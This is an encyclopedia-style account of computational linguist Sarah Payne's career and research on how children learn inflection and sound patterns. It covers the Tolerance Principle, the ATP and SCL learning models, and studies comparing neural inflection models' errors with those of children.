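# Sarah Payne, computational linguist: career, research and views on language models

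## Education, collaborators and current position

Sarah Brogden Payne is a computational linguist and doctoral student at Stony Brook University, in New York State, who studies how children learn their first language. Payne works mostly on morphology (the structure of words) and phonology (the patterning of sounds). Payne's stated main goal is to develop "algorithmic accounts of how children learn their native language". These are step-by-step procedures that start from what a child could plausibly hear and end with a grammar. They should agree with experiments on children and with mathematical results about learning.

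Nearly all of this work concerns how children, who hear a limited amount of speech, arrive at a grammar that also covers words they have never heard. In a statement for Stony Brook University's *Fifteen SBU Student Researchers Earn SUNY GREAT Awards* (2023), Payne said that children learn much of the structure of their language on vocabularies of under a thousand words, while language models need orders of magnitude more data and still do not perform like humans. Payne judges whether a model is human-like by whether it makes the errors that children make, at the stage when children make them, on about as much data as children get. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a model can be fluent and score close to 100 percent yet still fail this test.

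### The University of Pennsylvania and ADAM

Payne completed a BA in linguistics and computer science, with a minor in cognitive science, at the University of Pennsylvania in May 2022. They worked there mainly with Charles Yang, a linguist who builds mathematical models of language acquisition. Under Yang's Tolerance Principle, a rule that covers N words is productive, meaning that speakers extend it freely to new words, only if it has at most N / ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. A rule that covers 100 words can have at most 21 exceptions. Payne and Yang's joint learning models use this threshold to determine when the simulated child stops memorizing and starts to generalize. Payne wrote their bachelor's thesis on how children find out which grammatical distinctions their language marks on words.

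While at Penn, Payne joined ADAM, a project that Penn ran with the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it. The report *ADAM* (Gabbard, Beser and colleagues, 2021), which Payne wrote with seven others, describes software for simulating "grounded" language learning. Children hear words while looking at things, so a realistic simulation should pair each utterance with a scene.

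In ADAM, an experimenter writes short templates for scenes in a virtual world, and the software fills them in to produce scenes such as a person picking up a cup or a dog rolling a ball. From each scene it generates an utterance, in English or Chinese, and a rough description of what an 18-month-old would perceive. The description includes the shapes and parts of objects, their approximate relative sizes, who is speaking and what the speaker is looking at. The learning algorithm receives only the utterance and this description, not the scene itself or the experimenter's list of categories.

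The team supplied four learning algorithms, three of which correspond to positions in a dispute about how children learn words. On one view, a child tracks everything in sight whenever a word comes up and slowly settles on the best match. On another, the child makes a single guess at once, keeps it while it fits and replaces it when it fails. Pursuit, a model by Stevens, Gleitman, Trueswell and Yang, is between the two. The learner keeps only the meanings it has guessed, but strengthens or weakens each guess as evidence accumulates.

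From a sample set of scenes, the software learned that *on* requires contact as well as being above, that only things with a circular cross-section *roll*, and that people *drink* only liquids. These are illustrations from a small hand-built world in which the hard work of visual perception is already done, so they are better evidence that the software works than that children learn this way. Gabbard and colleagues also mention that complex scenes could be slow to process and that the system learned only surface templates for sentences, without syntactic structure.

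ADAM simplifies English by treating the plural ending as a separate word, so no learner has to discover that *dogs* is *dog* plus *-s*. Payne's own later models are about how a child makes that kind of discovery. In *Research*, Payne also lists a 2021 conference paper by seven of the eight ADAM authors. It is about generic knowledge, which is knowledge about kinds of things (birds fly) rather than individuals.

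### A summer project at MIT

In the summer of 2021 Payne worked with Roger Levy's group at MIT, this time on adult readers. Garden path sentences initially mislead readers. In "When the dog bit the doctor took off the restraint", for example, people tend to read the doctor as the dog's victim and then have trouble at *took*, which rules out that reading. A common way to predict such trouble is surprisal, log(1/P(w|C)), where P(w|C) is the probability a language model assigns to the word w after the context C. Improbable words have high surprisal and should take longer to read, but for garden path sentences surprisal predicts a smaller slowdown than people show.

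Payne, Qian and colleagues tried to close this gap in *Particle Filtering with Neural Language Models* by limiting the model's memory. Levy, Reali and Griffiths had already presented a limited-memory model of sentence comprehension in 2008, in *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing*. The MIT project combined limited memory with a neural network, trained on 1.75 million sentences, that builds a syntactic tree as it processes a sentence.

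The network could hold only k partial trees at once (k = 5 in the main comparisons), and the group tried three ways of choosing them. The first, beam search, keeps the k highest-scoring trees. The second, particle filtering, works by chance:

1. It extends each tree by randomly sampled steps until the tree reaches the next word.
2. It weights each tree by how probable that tree made the word that actually came.
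3. It draws a new set of k trees according to those weights, so that trees which predicted badly tend to drop out.

With so few trees, the estimate of P is noisy. Because log(1/P) is convex, this noise raises surprisal on average (Jensen's inequality), so the memory limit should move the predictions in the right direction. The third method, particle filtering with resampling, samples 100 continuations before cutting back to five. This follows the network's probabilities more closely without enlarging the memory.

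Resampling helped partly. Leaving out the comma after *bit* should cause more trouble at *took* than leaving it out after *struggled*, which takes no object, and only the third method reproduced this difference. In another type of garden path sentence, however, surprisal jumped at the decisive word even in the versions that people read without difficulty, and its relative size from word to word did not match the human data. The test sets were small, with 24 and 27 groups of four sentences. Payne and colleagues concluded that the model still did not fully predict the human effects. On a poster about the project, they singled out the network's inability to recover when the next word arrives if it has predicted the wrong structure.

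This work is not closely related to child language, but its testing method is similar to that of Payne's later papers. The group already had human measurements for the same kinds of sentence, and it judged the network by whether it had difficulty in the same places as people.

### Stony Brook

Payne entered the PhD program in linguistics at Stony Brook in 2022, with Jordan Kodner and Jeffrey Heinz as co-advisers. Kodner works on algorithmic models of how children acquire grammar, especially morphology, and their implications for language change and for language technology where data are scarce. According to Stony Brook University's *Jordan Kodner* page, Kodner did a PhD at Penn, advised by Yang and Mitch Marcus, another of the ADAM authors. Payne, Kodner and Yang had already published together in 2021, so Payne's work at Stony Brook largely continued an existing line of research. Kodner's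 main influence on Payne's research is the comparison between engineering systems and children, which the two have pursued in a series of papers on neural networks that inflect words.

Stony Brook University's *Linguistics Faculty* page lists Heinz's fields as including phonology, mathematical linguistics and computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned, from what data and with what resources. The habit of asking which patterns a given kind of learner could acquire at all, before running anything on a corpus, comes from these fields. Payne follows it in a 2024 single-author paper on an algorithm for learning grammars of permitted and forbidden sequences, and in the newest publication listed under her name in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics.

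That 2026 paper is about Arabic, where many words consist of a root of a few consonants set into a pattern of vowels. A classic analysis matches the consonants to their slots from left to right. Jardine showed earlier that, for representations of unlimited length, this matching is too complex to belong to a class of simple computations called regular, which cast doubt on whether speakers could do it. Payne proves that this doubt does not apply to Arabic. Because Arabic roots have a limited length, first-order logic, a fairly weak formal language, is enough to define the matching. Kodner, Payne and Heinz wrote the 2023 reply to Piantadosi's claim that language models refute Chomsky's approach. The reply reflects the outlook of all three of Payne's advisers and mentors.

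Payne holds two fellowships, one from the National Science Foundation's (NSF) Graduate Research Fellowship Program and one from Stony Brook's Institute for Advanced Computational Science (Payne and Kodner, *Some Innate Characteristics of Neural Models of Morphological Inflection*, 2025). Payne's March 2023 award from the State University of New York (SUNY) was one of 33, each worth $5,000, given to students who had won recognition from the NSF program or its counterpart at the National Institutes of Health (SUNY, 2023).

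Payne's website still listed them as a PhD student in November 2025. The Arabic paper has come out since then. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public notice of a dissertation defence or a new post, so "doctoral student" is the best available description, though the website entry is about a year old.

### Inflection and children's errors

Most of Payne's work concerns inflection, which is changing a word's form to express a grammatical category such as tense or number. For example, *walk* becomes *walked* and *dog* becomes *dogs*. The lemma is the dictionary form that stands for the whole set, as *walk* does for *walks*, *walked* and *walking*. English forms most past tenses with *-ed*, and this rule is productive, meaning that speakers apply it to new words. An English speaker given the made-up verb *wug* will readily produce *wugged*, which they cannot have memorized. Children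 have to learn irregular forms, such as *kept* from *keep* and *went* from *go*, by hearing them.

Children make one kind of past-tense error much more often than its opposite. Overregularization means applying the productive rule to an irregular word, as in *goed* for *went* or *feeled* for *felt*. Over-irregularization means applying an irregular pattern to a word that doesn't take it, as in *wope* for *wiped*, or *wang* as the past tense of *wing*, on the model of *sing* and *sang*. Payne (2025), in *Are Neural Networks Good Linguistic Models*, a talk for teenagers, calls the first "super common" and the second "exceedingly rare". This difference is hard to explain if children simply go by resemblance, since *wing* sounds a lot like *sing*.

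A child may say *felt* correctly at first, then say *feeled* for a while, and later return to *felt*. Researchers call this temporary drop in accuracy a developmental regression, or U-shaped learning, after the shape of the accuracy curve. It comes when the child has learned that *-ed* is productive. Accuracy on regular verbs rises sharply, while accuracy on irregular verbs falls for a time because the child applies the new rule too widely. The child learns all this from little input, which Payne puts at no more than about 1,000 different words, most of them infrequent and most heard in only a fraction of their possible forms.

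### The past tense debate

These facts about English verbs became a test case for theories of the mind in 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a small neural network that took in the sounds of a verb and produced its past tense. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, explain that this was surprising because linguists had assumed that speakers need a rule for *baked* and a memory store for *took*, whereas the network handled regular, irregular and invented verbs by one procedure, with no explicit rule. It also appeared to overregularize and to go through the U-shaped curve. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique. The network produced bizarre forms such as *membled* for the past tense of *mail*, and its U-shaped curve was an artifact of its training, because Rumelhart and McClelland had given it mostly irregular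 verbs first and then mostly regular ones. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (1994) reports that it gave wrong or ambiguous answers for 37 of 86 test verbs. If the network was right in principle, knowledge of language might not consist of rules, and children might learn it with general-purpose mechanisms and no special endowment for grammar. Seidenberg and Plaut, who come from the network side, think it unclear who "won".

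Payne is closer to the critics, but credits the 1986 network with using a realistic amount of training data (420 verbs), which later networks often don't. In the same talk, Payne discusses the psychologist Gary Marcus's 1995 conjecture that networks of this type will always match the statistical distribution of their input and never settle on a single productive process. Payne admits that Marcus had little evidence for this at the time, but adds that nobody has disproved it in the thirty years since. That doesn't show the conjecture is true. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) argued that modern networks escape most of Pinker and Prince's objections to the 1986 model, but Payne and Kodner dispute this.

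## How children learn word forms and sound patterns

Payne's own models are based on the assumption that a child does settle on a productive rule, and are meant to predict when. A child who says *felt* hears much the same English some months later when saying *feeled*, so the prediction has to depend on something that changes in the child, which in these models is vocabulary.

### The Tolerance Principle

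Yang's Tolerance Principle sets one condition for a rule that covers N words and has e exceptions:

e ≤ N / ln N

Both numbers come from the child's vocabulary. Each word counts once, however often the child hears it, and the formula has no adjustable settings. Yang derives the threshold from the hypothesis that children generalize when a rule lets them retrieve words faster.

If a child knows 20 verbs, 8 of them irregular, *-ed* has too many exceptions to be a productive rule, because the limit is 20 / ln 20, or about 6.7. The child has to memorize *walked* just like *felt*. Once the child knows 50 verbs, 12 of them irregular, the limit is 50 / ln 50, or about 12.8, so the rule becomes productive and the child starts saying *feeled*. The tolerated share of exceptions shrinks as the vocabulary grows, from 43 percent of 10 words to 22 percent of 100. This makes it easier to generalize from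 a small vocabulary, and several of Payne's explanations depend on it.

Children also know many verbs they have never heard in the past tense. Yang's Sufficiency Principle treats every unheard form as a possible exception. A child who has heard a rule apply to M of the N words it could cover will generalize it when N − M ≤ N / ln N. For example, a child who knows 10 verbs and has heard 7 of them with *-ed* can extend the rule, because the 3 remaining verbs are within the limit of 4.3, but a child who has heard only 5 of them with *-ed* can't.

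The most direct tests use artificial materials, where the experimenter controls both counts. Payne's bachelor's thesis, *When Collisions Are a Good Thing* (2022), reviews several. Schuler, Yang and Newport taught children nine nouns, for which the threshold is 4.1 exceptions. When five nouns took the plural ending *-ka* and four were exceptions, the children added *-ka* to new nouns almost every time. When three took it and six didn't, they mostly gave new nouns no ending.

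A child who followed the majority would do the same. Emond and Shi therefore played infants 16 sentences, 5 or 6 of which lacked a certain change of word order. The threshold for 16 sentences is about 5.8 exceptions. The infants generalized with 5 exceptions but not with 6. A preference for the majority can't explain this difference, because most sentences showed the change in both conditions. This is the strongest result in Payne's review, though it concerns word order rather than inflection.

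### Abduction of Tolerable Productivity

The principle can judge a rule, but someone has to propose the rule first, and in earlier applications that was the researcher. Belth, Payne and colleagues (2021), in *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity*, automated this step. Their model, Abduction of Tolerable Productivity (ATP), takes in lemmas with their inflected forms and grammatical features, such as *walk*, *walked* and "third person singular past". It then works as follows:

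1. It takes the most frequent ending in the whole vocabulary and tests whether the remaining words are few enough to count as exceptions.
2. If they are, it stores the rule and memorizes the exceptions.
3. If they aren't, it looks for a feature to divide the words by. This can be a grammatical feature, such as past or feminine, or the sound at the end of the lemma. It picks the feature whose words agree most on a single ending.
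4. It separates the words that have the feature from those that don't, and starts again on each group.
5. Where no rule passes and no features remain, it memorizes the words one by one.

In her talk *Getting the Right Stuff Wrong*, Payne (2023) illustrates this with eleven verb forms. Five end in *-ed*, four end in *-s*, and two are irregular (*ate* and *thought*). As a rule for all eleven, *-ed* has six exceptions, which is above the limit of 4.6. The model then separates the seven past forms from the rest. Among the past forms, *-ed* has two exceptions, which is below the limit of 3.6, so it becomes the rule for the past tense. The other four forms all take *-s*.

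For English, Belth and colleagues used child-directed speech from CHILDES to simulate 100 children whose vocabularies grew from 50 to 1,000 words. The simulated children learned *-ing* and the plural *-s* from their first 50 words but needed around 500 to learn *-ed*, which has far more exceptions. Real children acquire the endings in a similar order. In a separate past-tense test, accuracy on irregular verbs the model had already seen dropped twice, at the same points as the two largest jumps in accuracy on new verbs. Children show the same developmental regression. Once the model had a rule, all its errors on new verbs were overregularizations.

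German plurals are harder because none of the five main endings (*-(e)n*, *-e*, *-er*, *-s* and no ending) is common enough to be the general rule, so the model has to divide the nouns by gender and final sounds. Belth and colleagues used 442 nouns from speech to one German child and removed umlauts, the vowel changes that accompany some plurals. The model learned the common endings within 100 words. But only about 20 percent of the simulated children learned *-s*, the ending German speakers extend to new words such as *iPhones*. The sample may have been too small, since it contained only eight nouns with *-s*, and a child in an earlier diary study began to overuse *-s* when she knew about 50 such nouns.

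The group compared ATP with Kirov and Cotterell's neural network, trained on the same vocabularies. ATP was more accurate on English verbs at every vocabulary size. On German nouns, it was more accurate with vocabularies of up to 240 words, but the difference was not significant beyond that. The small training sets favor ATP, which was built for them, but children also learn from small vocabularies.

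Belth and colleagues then used 24 invented German nouns that McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez had tested on both German speakers and the network. They ran ATP on 500 samples of 400 nouns and treated each run as one speaker. When ATP had no information about gender, its choices correlated significantly with people's for every ending except *-e*, with correlations from 0.43 for *-(e)n* to 0.64 for *-s*. The network's choices had not matched people's in this way, although it was trained on 8,700 words.

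However, the human participants had seen each noun with the neuter article *das*. When ATP also treated the nouns as neuter, its correlation for *-s* fell to 0.3 and its correlation for *-(e)n* became negative (−0.26). The model's good match with people therefore depends partly on leaving out gender information that the participants had. Belth and colleagues suggest that people may ignore gender when it conflicts with the sound of a word, but they did not test this.

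### The Sufficient Contrast Learner

ATP is given features such as "past" and "plural", but children have to discover them because languages differ in what they mark. English verbs mark tense, for example, and Chinese verbs don't. Payne addressed this problem in the thesis and in a conference talk published as a paper in 2023 (Payne (2022), in *Contrast, Sufficiency, and the Acquisition of Morphological Marking*). The resulting model is the Sufficient Contrast Learner (SCL).

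SCL searches for what Payne calls collisions, cases where one lemma has two different forms, such as *walk* and *walked*. It assumes that a difference in form goes with a difference in meaning, an idea known as the Principle of Contrast. Infants could plausibly notice collisions. In experiments that Payne cites, six-month-olds related invented words ending in *-s* to their stems, long before children know what the ending means.

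A child shouldn't conclude from one collision, such as *I am* and *you are*, that English verbs generally mark person, because *I walk* and *you walk* use the same verb form. SCL therefore applies the Sufficiency Principle. In an example from Payne's talk, the learner knows five *-ing* forms and has met four of the verbs without *-ing*. That leaves one verb unaccounted for, which is under the limit of 3.1. The learner concludes that English marks *-ing* forms, divides its vocabulary accordingly and searches each part for further contrasts.

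In the thesis, SCL identified *-ing* first, then the third person singular and finally the past tense, which is the order in which children learn them. It needed 188 verbs to finish, and a later version needed 112. Both figures are realistic, because a three-year-old knows at most about 1,000 words, roughly a quarter of them verbs. SCL only has to detect that two forms differ, not how they differ, so Payne could also run it on Hebrew, where much of the inflection is in the vowels inside the word.

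In Spanish, the model learned number before person, whereas studies of children report the opposite. Payne treats this as a prediction to test, but it may just be a mismatch with how children learn. In English, the model learned the past tense separately for different persons and numbers, even though *-ed* is the same for all of them. The model also gets the meaning of each form from an annotated database. Payne suggests combining the model with others that learn meanings from scenes, as the algorithms in ADAM do.

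### "Papa have it"

SCL offers an explanation of why young children often leave out the third-person ending, as in "Papa have it", but rarely add a wrong one, as in "I has it". On Payne's account, a child at this stage hasn't yet discovered that the third person singular is different in English. All the forms are still in one group, and because no ending is productive for the whole group, the child leaves the ending off.

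Linguists use the term root infinitives for the wider phenomenon, in which children use an infinitive as the main verb of a statement, as when a French child says *cacher la crayon* ("hide the pencil"). Legate and Yang (2007) describe this stage as brief in Spanish and long in English, with French in between. They attribute these differences to how often children hear verb forms that show tense in each language.

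In *Making good on BADS*, Payne and Yang derive the same order from the Tolerance Principle. In all three languages, children generally learn agreement (the marking of person and number) before tense. SCL therefore divides the verbs by agreement first and looks for tense within each group. Spanish has five or six agreement distinctions, spoken French has two and English has one. More distinctions mean smaller groups, and the principle allows a larger share of exceptions in smaller groups, so the learner finds tense soonest in Spanish. In *Root Infinitives and the Acquisition of Morphological Marking*, Payne (2024) reports that simulations of the three languages gave the right order.

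Predicting the right order for three languages is modest evidence, since other theories predict the same order. Freudenthal, Pine and Gobet (2010) compared Legate and Yang's account with their own model, MOSAIC, on five languages and found that both fitted reasonably well. Only MOSAIC explained why the verbs children hear mostly as infinitives are the ones they wrongly use as infinitives. SCL is about categories and doesn't directly predict such differences between verbs, but it allows for them, because Payne and Yang say that a child without a rule relies on memorized forms.

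Others doubt that learning is what makes root infinitives disappear. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022), a widely held view is that they disappear through biological maturation, because the stage ends by about age three without any marked change in what children hear. Payne's account doesn't need such a change, since the child's vocabulary keeps growing.

### Rare errors and objections to the principle

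Wolfgang Dressler and colleagues raised an objection based on what they call blind alley developments, which are rare, systematic errors that a child makes briefly and then drops. They argued that if children generalize only with enough support from the input, such errors should never appear, or should disappear at once. Payne and Yang reply that the relevant counts come from the words the child has learned so far, not from everything the child hears.

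Payne (2025), in *Possible and probable errors in child language*, works this out for *swang*, which some children say for *swung*. Payne assumes that children learn frequent verbs first:

- Among the 200 most frequent verbs in speech to children, 76 are irregular. The limit is 37, so *-ed* fails and the learner turns to smaller groups.
- Three of these verbs end in *-ing*, namely *bring*, *sing* and *ring*. Two of them change the vowel to *a* in the past tense, and the rule can tolerate *brought* as an exception. The child can now say *swang*.
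- Among the 800 most frequent verbs, eight end in *-ing*. Only three follow the pattern, and five exceptions are more than the limit of 3.8. The child gives up the rule.

A child who learns the verbs in another order may never make the error, which would explain why it is rare. Payne also explains why children don't use *stought* as the past tense of *stink*, by analogy with *thought*. A rule covering both *think* and *bring* would also apply to *drink*, *ring*, *sing* and *sting*, and four exceptions out of six verbs are too many.

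This second calculation depends on how broadly the rule is defined. Among *bring*, *sing* and *ring* alone, the pattern of *brought* would pass, because it has two exceptions and the limit for three words is 2.7. With so few words the threshold excludes very little, and ATP gets the right result largely because it tries the most frequent pattern first.

Other blind alleys have no clear model in the input. One Greek boy marked the subjunctive by lengthening a vowel (*ká:ni*) and two weeks later by repeating a syllable (*ka-káni*), although Greek uses neither for this purpose. Payne accepts that the Tolerance Principle does little to predict which form a child will invent, and for that borrows from Dressler's own theory, in which children prefer forms that resemble their meaning. The principle predicts when such an error can begin and end. Nobody has the vocabulary counts needed to check this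 for the Greek boy. The same problem limits most applications to real children, because the predictions are exact only when N and e are known, and researchers usually have to estimate them from word frequencies.

Researchers also disagree about whether productivity is all or nothing. Albright and Hayes's 2003 model gives each rule a degree of confidence and weighs several possible past tenses against each other. Payne and Yang point to the fact that children overregularize often but over-irregularize very rarely, which fits a yes-or-no threshold. Adults do vary in their answers on invented German nouns, and ATP reproduces some of this variation only because each simulated speaker has a different vocabulary.

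### Sound patterns and Arabic roots

In *A Cautious Generalization Goes a Long Way*, Khalifa, Payne and colleagues (2023) built a system that learns from a corpus how sounds change in Arabic words. It begins with a separate rule for each word and extends a rule to new words only if that rule is reliable enough in the training data. The group compared its rules with experts' descriptions and tested the system on small data sets and several dialects. They built it largely because writing such rules by hand is expensive, especially for spoken dialects with no standard spelling.

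Speakers also know which sequences of sounds their language permits. English speakers, for example, accept *blick* as a possible word but not *bnick*. A grammar can list either the permitted sequences or the banned ones. In Heinz's String Extension Learning, which Payne (2024) discussed in a talk at MIT, the learner records every sequence of k sounds that it hears, where k is fixed. With k = 2, hearing *blick* adds *bl* to the permitted pairs. A well-known alternative by Hayes and Wilson uses weighted constraints to give each form a probability.

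In *A Generalized Algorithm for Learning Positive and Negative Grammars* (2024), Payne extended an algorithm by Chandlee and colleagues that learned only bans. The algorithm works on representations in which one sound can have several properties, so that *b* is both voiced and a stop. A single statement can then cover a whole class of sounds. Payne showed that if k is fixed, the same approach learns both positive and negative grammars, and proved that it finds the most general grammars that cover the data. The proof does not show whether children search in this way.

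The 2026 paper on Arabic is also about what a certain kind of computation can do. Its proof relies on the fact that Arabic roots, such as *k-t-b* in *kataba* ("he wrote"), have few consonants, so one can define each position directly. The first consonant is the one with no consonant before it, the second is the next one after that, and so on.

Definitions like these need only first-order logic, which can refer to individual positions in a word but not to arbitrary sets of them. Payne gives a full set of such definitions for matching roots and affixes to the template of slots, all of which apply in parallel rather than one after another. This proves that the traditional analysis is simple enough to compute, but it could still be wrong. *Is There Really Root-and-Pattern Morphology?*, a study of Classical Arabic, argues that roots made only of consonants cause theoretical and empirical problems,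 and that roots also contain vowels.

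## Testing whether neural networks learn inflection as children do

Payne and colleagues compare the errors of neural networks with those of children, because the two can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. English-speaking children overregularize roughly 5 to 10 percent of the irregular past tenses they produce (*feeled* for *felt*), but over-irregularize (*bote* for *bit*) only about 0.2 percent of the time. Researchers dispute the first figure, which varies from child to child, but the second is far smaller by any estimate. A third point of comparison is the developmental regression that children go through. In *Modeling the Acquisition of Inflectional Morphology* (2023), Payne adds that a model should be interpretable, so that researchers can see why it makes its errors.

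### Three languages, at most 1,000 words

Kodner, Khalifa, Payne and the University of Florida's Zoey Liu made the most detailed comparison in *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models* (2023). They suspected that earlier studies disagreed about networks because of differences in training data and measures of success. They chose three patterns that researchers have studied closely in children: the English past tense, German noun plurals and Arabic noun plurals.

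The English and German words came from child-directed speech. The Arabic recordings in CHILDES lack suitable annotation, so the group took its Arabic words from a collection of written Modern Standard Arabic. To imitate a growing vocabulary, each system learned from nested sets of 100, 200, 300 words and so on, up to 1,000 (600 for German). The largest English sets exceed the vocabulary of three-year-olds, who know only a few hundred verbs. None of the test words occurred in training, so every item was a version of the *wug* test.

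The group tested three neural systems, which used only two architectures, and one non-neural baseline. One neural system was a small, letter-by-letter version of the transformer, the type of network behind LLMs. The other two were versions of a transducer, a network that converts the lemma into the inflected form step by step. One version always takes the most likely next step, while the other keeps four candidates open. The baseline collects changes such as "add *-ed*" from the training words and applies the most common one for the given grammatical features.

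Most earlier studies had drawn training and test words uniformly at random from a list, so a rare verb was as likely to appear in training as *go*. Children learn frequent words first and have to work out the rarer ones. Kodner and colleagues therefore also drew words in proportion to their frequency, which puts common words in training and leaves rarer ones for the test. With 100 English training words, average accuracy was 66.32 percent under uniform sampling and 59.45 percent under weighted sampling. The transformer was affected most, with its accuracy at 100 words falling from 14.83 to 7.42 percent across the three languages. The difference between the sampling methods shrank as vocabularies grew, and averaged only about 2 points over all sizes and languages.

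The group drew five random samples for each condition. Accuracy typically differed by 5 or 6 points between the best and worst samples, more than the average effect of weighting. A study with a single sample could easily rank two systems in the wrong order.

### The errors in each language

With the full 1,000 English words, both versions of the transducer overregularized more often than they over-irregularized, as children do. Over-irregularizations such as *twet* for *tweeted* were still much too common. The transformer's errors were mostly over-irregularizations and unnatural forms.

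The group also followed the better version of the transducer as its vocabulary grew. Its error rate rose briefly at 300 words, but the extra errors were over-irregularizations, not the misplaced *-ed* endings seen in developmental regression. The mix of errors also fluctuated from one vocabulary size to the next.

The networks' best result was on German. Trained on 100 words, the transducer overused *-(e)n*, the most frequent plural ending and the usual one for feminine nouns. From 200 words on, it overused *-e*, which children also acquire early. At about 300 to 400 words, it overextended *-s* for a time, as a child in an earlier diary study did. Kodner and colleagues called the error rate "unacceptably high" but judged the order of learning roughly right.

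Arabic has two kinds of plural. Sound plurals add an ending, usually *-ūn* for masculine nouns and *-āt* for feminine ones. Broken plurals change the inside of the word, in about 30 patterns. Ravid and Farah found in 1999 that children learning Palestinian Arabic regress twice, because they overuse *-āt* both on masculine nouns and on nouns that need a broken plural. The transducer showed neither regression. It did often put a sound ending on a noun that needs a broken plural, as children do. But most of its errors were wrongly chosen broken patterns, such as *mashārīb* for *mashrūbāt* ("drinks"), which children rarely produce. Children also almost never give a feminine noun the masculine ending, whereas the transducer did so 20 times and gave a masculine noun the feminine ending 32 times.

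These comparisons are less reliable than the accuracy figures. Kodner and colleagues analyzed the errors in only one of their five samples, although their results show how much samples differ. The Arabic comparison is between networks trained on the written standard language and children learning a spoken dialect.

The test for regression was also limited because every test verb was new to the networks. It could show a surge of *-ed* errors, but not a network losing a form it had learned, as children do with *felt*. No such surge appeared. Still, according to Payne and Kodner, Belth and colleagues also found no regression when they trained Kirov and Cotterell's network on growing vocabularies.

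### How test design inflates scores

In *Morphological Inflection: A Reality Check* (Kodner, Payne and colleagues, 2023), the same four researchers examined how inflection systems are usually tested. Much of what they criticized comes from the SIGMORPHON shared tasks, competitions in which teams submit systems that inflect words in many languages. Each training item consists of a lemma, an inflected form and a set of grammatical features. The organizers make sure that no complete item appears in both training and test, but a lemma or a feature set can appear in both.

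Suppose a system has learned only *see–seeing* (present participle) and *sit–sat* (past). The test items can then be of four kinds:

- the past tense of *see*, where the system has met both the verb and the past tense, but not together
- the infinitive of *sit*, where only the verb is familiar
- the past tense of *eat*, where only the past tense is familiar
- the third person singular of *run*, where both are new

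Children face all four. In millions of words of Spanish child-directed speech, the median verb occurs in two of its roughly three dozen forms. Children therefore have to produce many combinations of verb and grammatical features that they have never heard.

The group tested the same four systems on Arabic, English, German, Spanish, Swahili and Turkish, with small training sets of 500 items and large ones of up to 2,000. Besides uniform and weighted sampling, it used a third method that keeps familiar feature sets to at most half of the test. Payne (2024), in *Morphological Generalization by Children & Computers*, gives the average accuracy for all three methods:

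| Sampling method | Test items with familiar features (small / large training set) | Average accuracy (small / large training set) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 80% / 96% | 66% / 79% |
| Weighted by frequency | 90% / 95% | 74% / 84% |
| At most half familiar | 49% / 50% | 55% / 61% |

Accuracy was higher on familiar feature sets than on new ones, by 48 points with small training sets and 50 points with large ones. It differed by less than 2 points between familiar and new lemmas. Ordinary tests consist mostly of items with familiar features, so they produce high scores that hide this weakness.

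In some languages, no learner could do better with new feature sets. Someone who has never met the English past tense, for example, can't guess *-ed*. But Turkish and Swahili usually mark each feature with its own part of the word. In an example from Payne's talk, a learner who knows the Turkish accusative plural *guakamoleleri* and the dative singular *guakamoleye* can work out the dative plural, *guakamolelere*. The systems should therefore have done better with new feature sets in these two languages. But with large training sets, the gap was 39 points for Swahili and 52 for Turkish, compared with 36 for both German and Arabic.

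Uniform sampling is less like a child's experience than weighted sampling, but it does not always inflate scores. Weighted sampling lowered scores in the three-language study, whereas in this table it raised them on average, although English still scored higher under uniform sampling. Scores may have risen partly because frequent words bring more familiar features into the test. That can't fully explain the rise, because the shares of familiar features are almost equal with large training sets.

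### Tests written for particular languages

Researchers can't control which grammatical patterns a randomly sampled test includes. In *Exploring Linguistic Probes for Morphological Generalization*, Kodner, Khalifa and Payne (2023) therefore wrote 13 tests, or probes, for particular patterns in English, Spanish and Swahili verbs. They ran the probes on Kirov and Cotterell's network, the transformer and the transducer.

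One test uses the Spanish future tense, which adds a personal ending to the infinitive. These endings resemble those of most other tenses. The group hid the future-tense forms for five of the seven combinations of person and number and asked the systems to supply them. A system could succeed by connecting the remaining future forms with the personal endings of other tenses.

The slides for *Exploring Linguistic Probes for Morphological Inflection* (2023) show that the three systems generalized differently. Kirov and Cotterell's network did reasonably well only on two Spanish probes that required it to extend endings across verb classes. It could not generalize to new feature sets at all. The transformer did especially well on Swahili, while the transducer's Swahili results varied greatly from sample to sample.

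The group made the English probes impossible on purpose, to see what the systems would guess. When it withheld the infinitive, which is the same as the lemma, no system left the verb unchanged. They added *-ing*, *-ed* or *-s* instead. When the group relabeled the missing form as "present", the transformer and the transducer mostly chose *-ing* or *-s*, the endings of the present participle and the third person singular. These two systems had evidently learned something about the label "present", but not enough to find the right form.

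English spelling is unlikely to explain the networks' odd errors. The three-language study had used spelling rather than sounds, but Kodner and colleagues ran every probe on both and found no significant difference.

### How much unfamiliar lemmas matter

The finding that new lemmas lowered scores by less than 2 points contradicted earlier work. Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty (2022), in *(Un)solving Morphological Inflection*, had reported an average drop of 30 points when none of the test lemmas appeared in training. The drop was as high as 95 points for languages with little data and about 10 for those with plenty.

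Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, traced part of the disagreement to experimental design. Goldman and colleagues had compared systems trained on two different sets. Lemmas from the first set could recur in the test, while those from the second could not, and the second set also contained about 29 percent fewer lemmas. Any drop in performance could therefore come from the harder test or from having fewer lemmas in training.

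Payne and Kodner used one training set of 7,000 items for each of 36 languages. Half the test items had lemmas seen in training, and almost all feature sets were familiar. Average accuracy was 92.2 percent on familiar lemmas and 80.9 percent on new ones, a drop of 11 points. The drop was 17 points for the transformer, 9 for the transducer and 8 for DeepSpin, a recurrent network trained on many languages at once. Accuracy on new lemmas rose with the number of lemmas in training, most steeply for the transformer.

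The missing lemmas account for only a small part of the difference between 30 and 11. Payne and Kodner repeated Goldman and colleagues' experiment on three language families and used a statistical model to estimate the result with equal numbers of lemmas. The estimated drop was only 2.5 points smaller on average, and 4.9 points smaller for the transformer. The choice of languages and systems probably matters more. Payne and Kodner left out languages with very little data, so their median training set had 1,015 lemmas, compared with 141 in the earlier study. They also included the transducer, which performs better on new lemmas than a weaker network in the original comparison.

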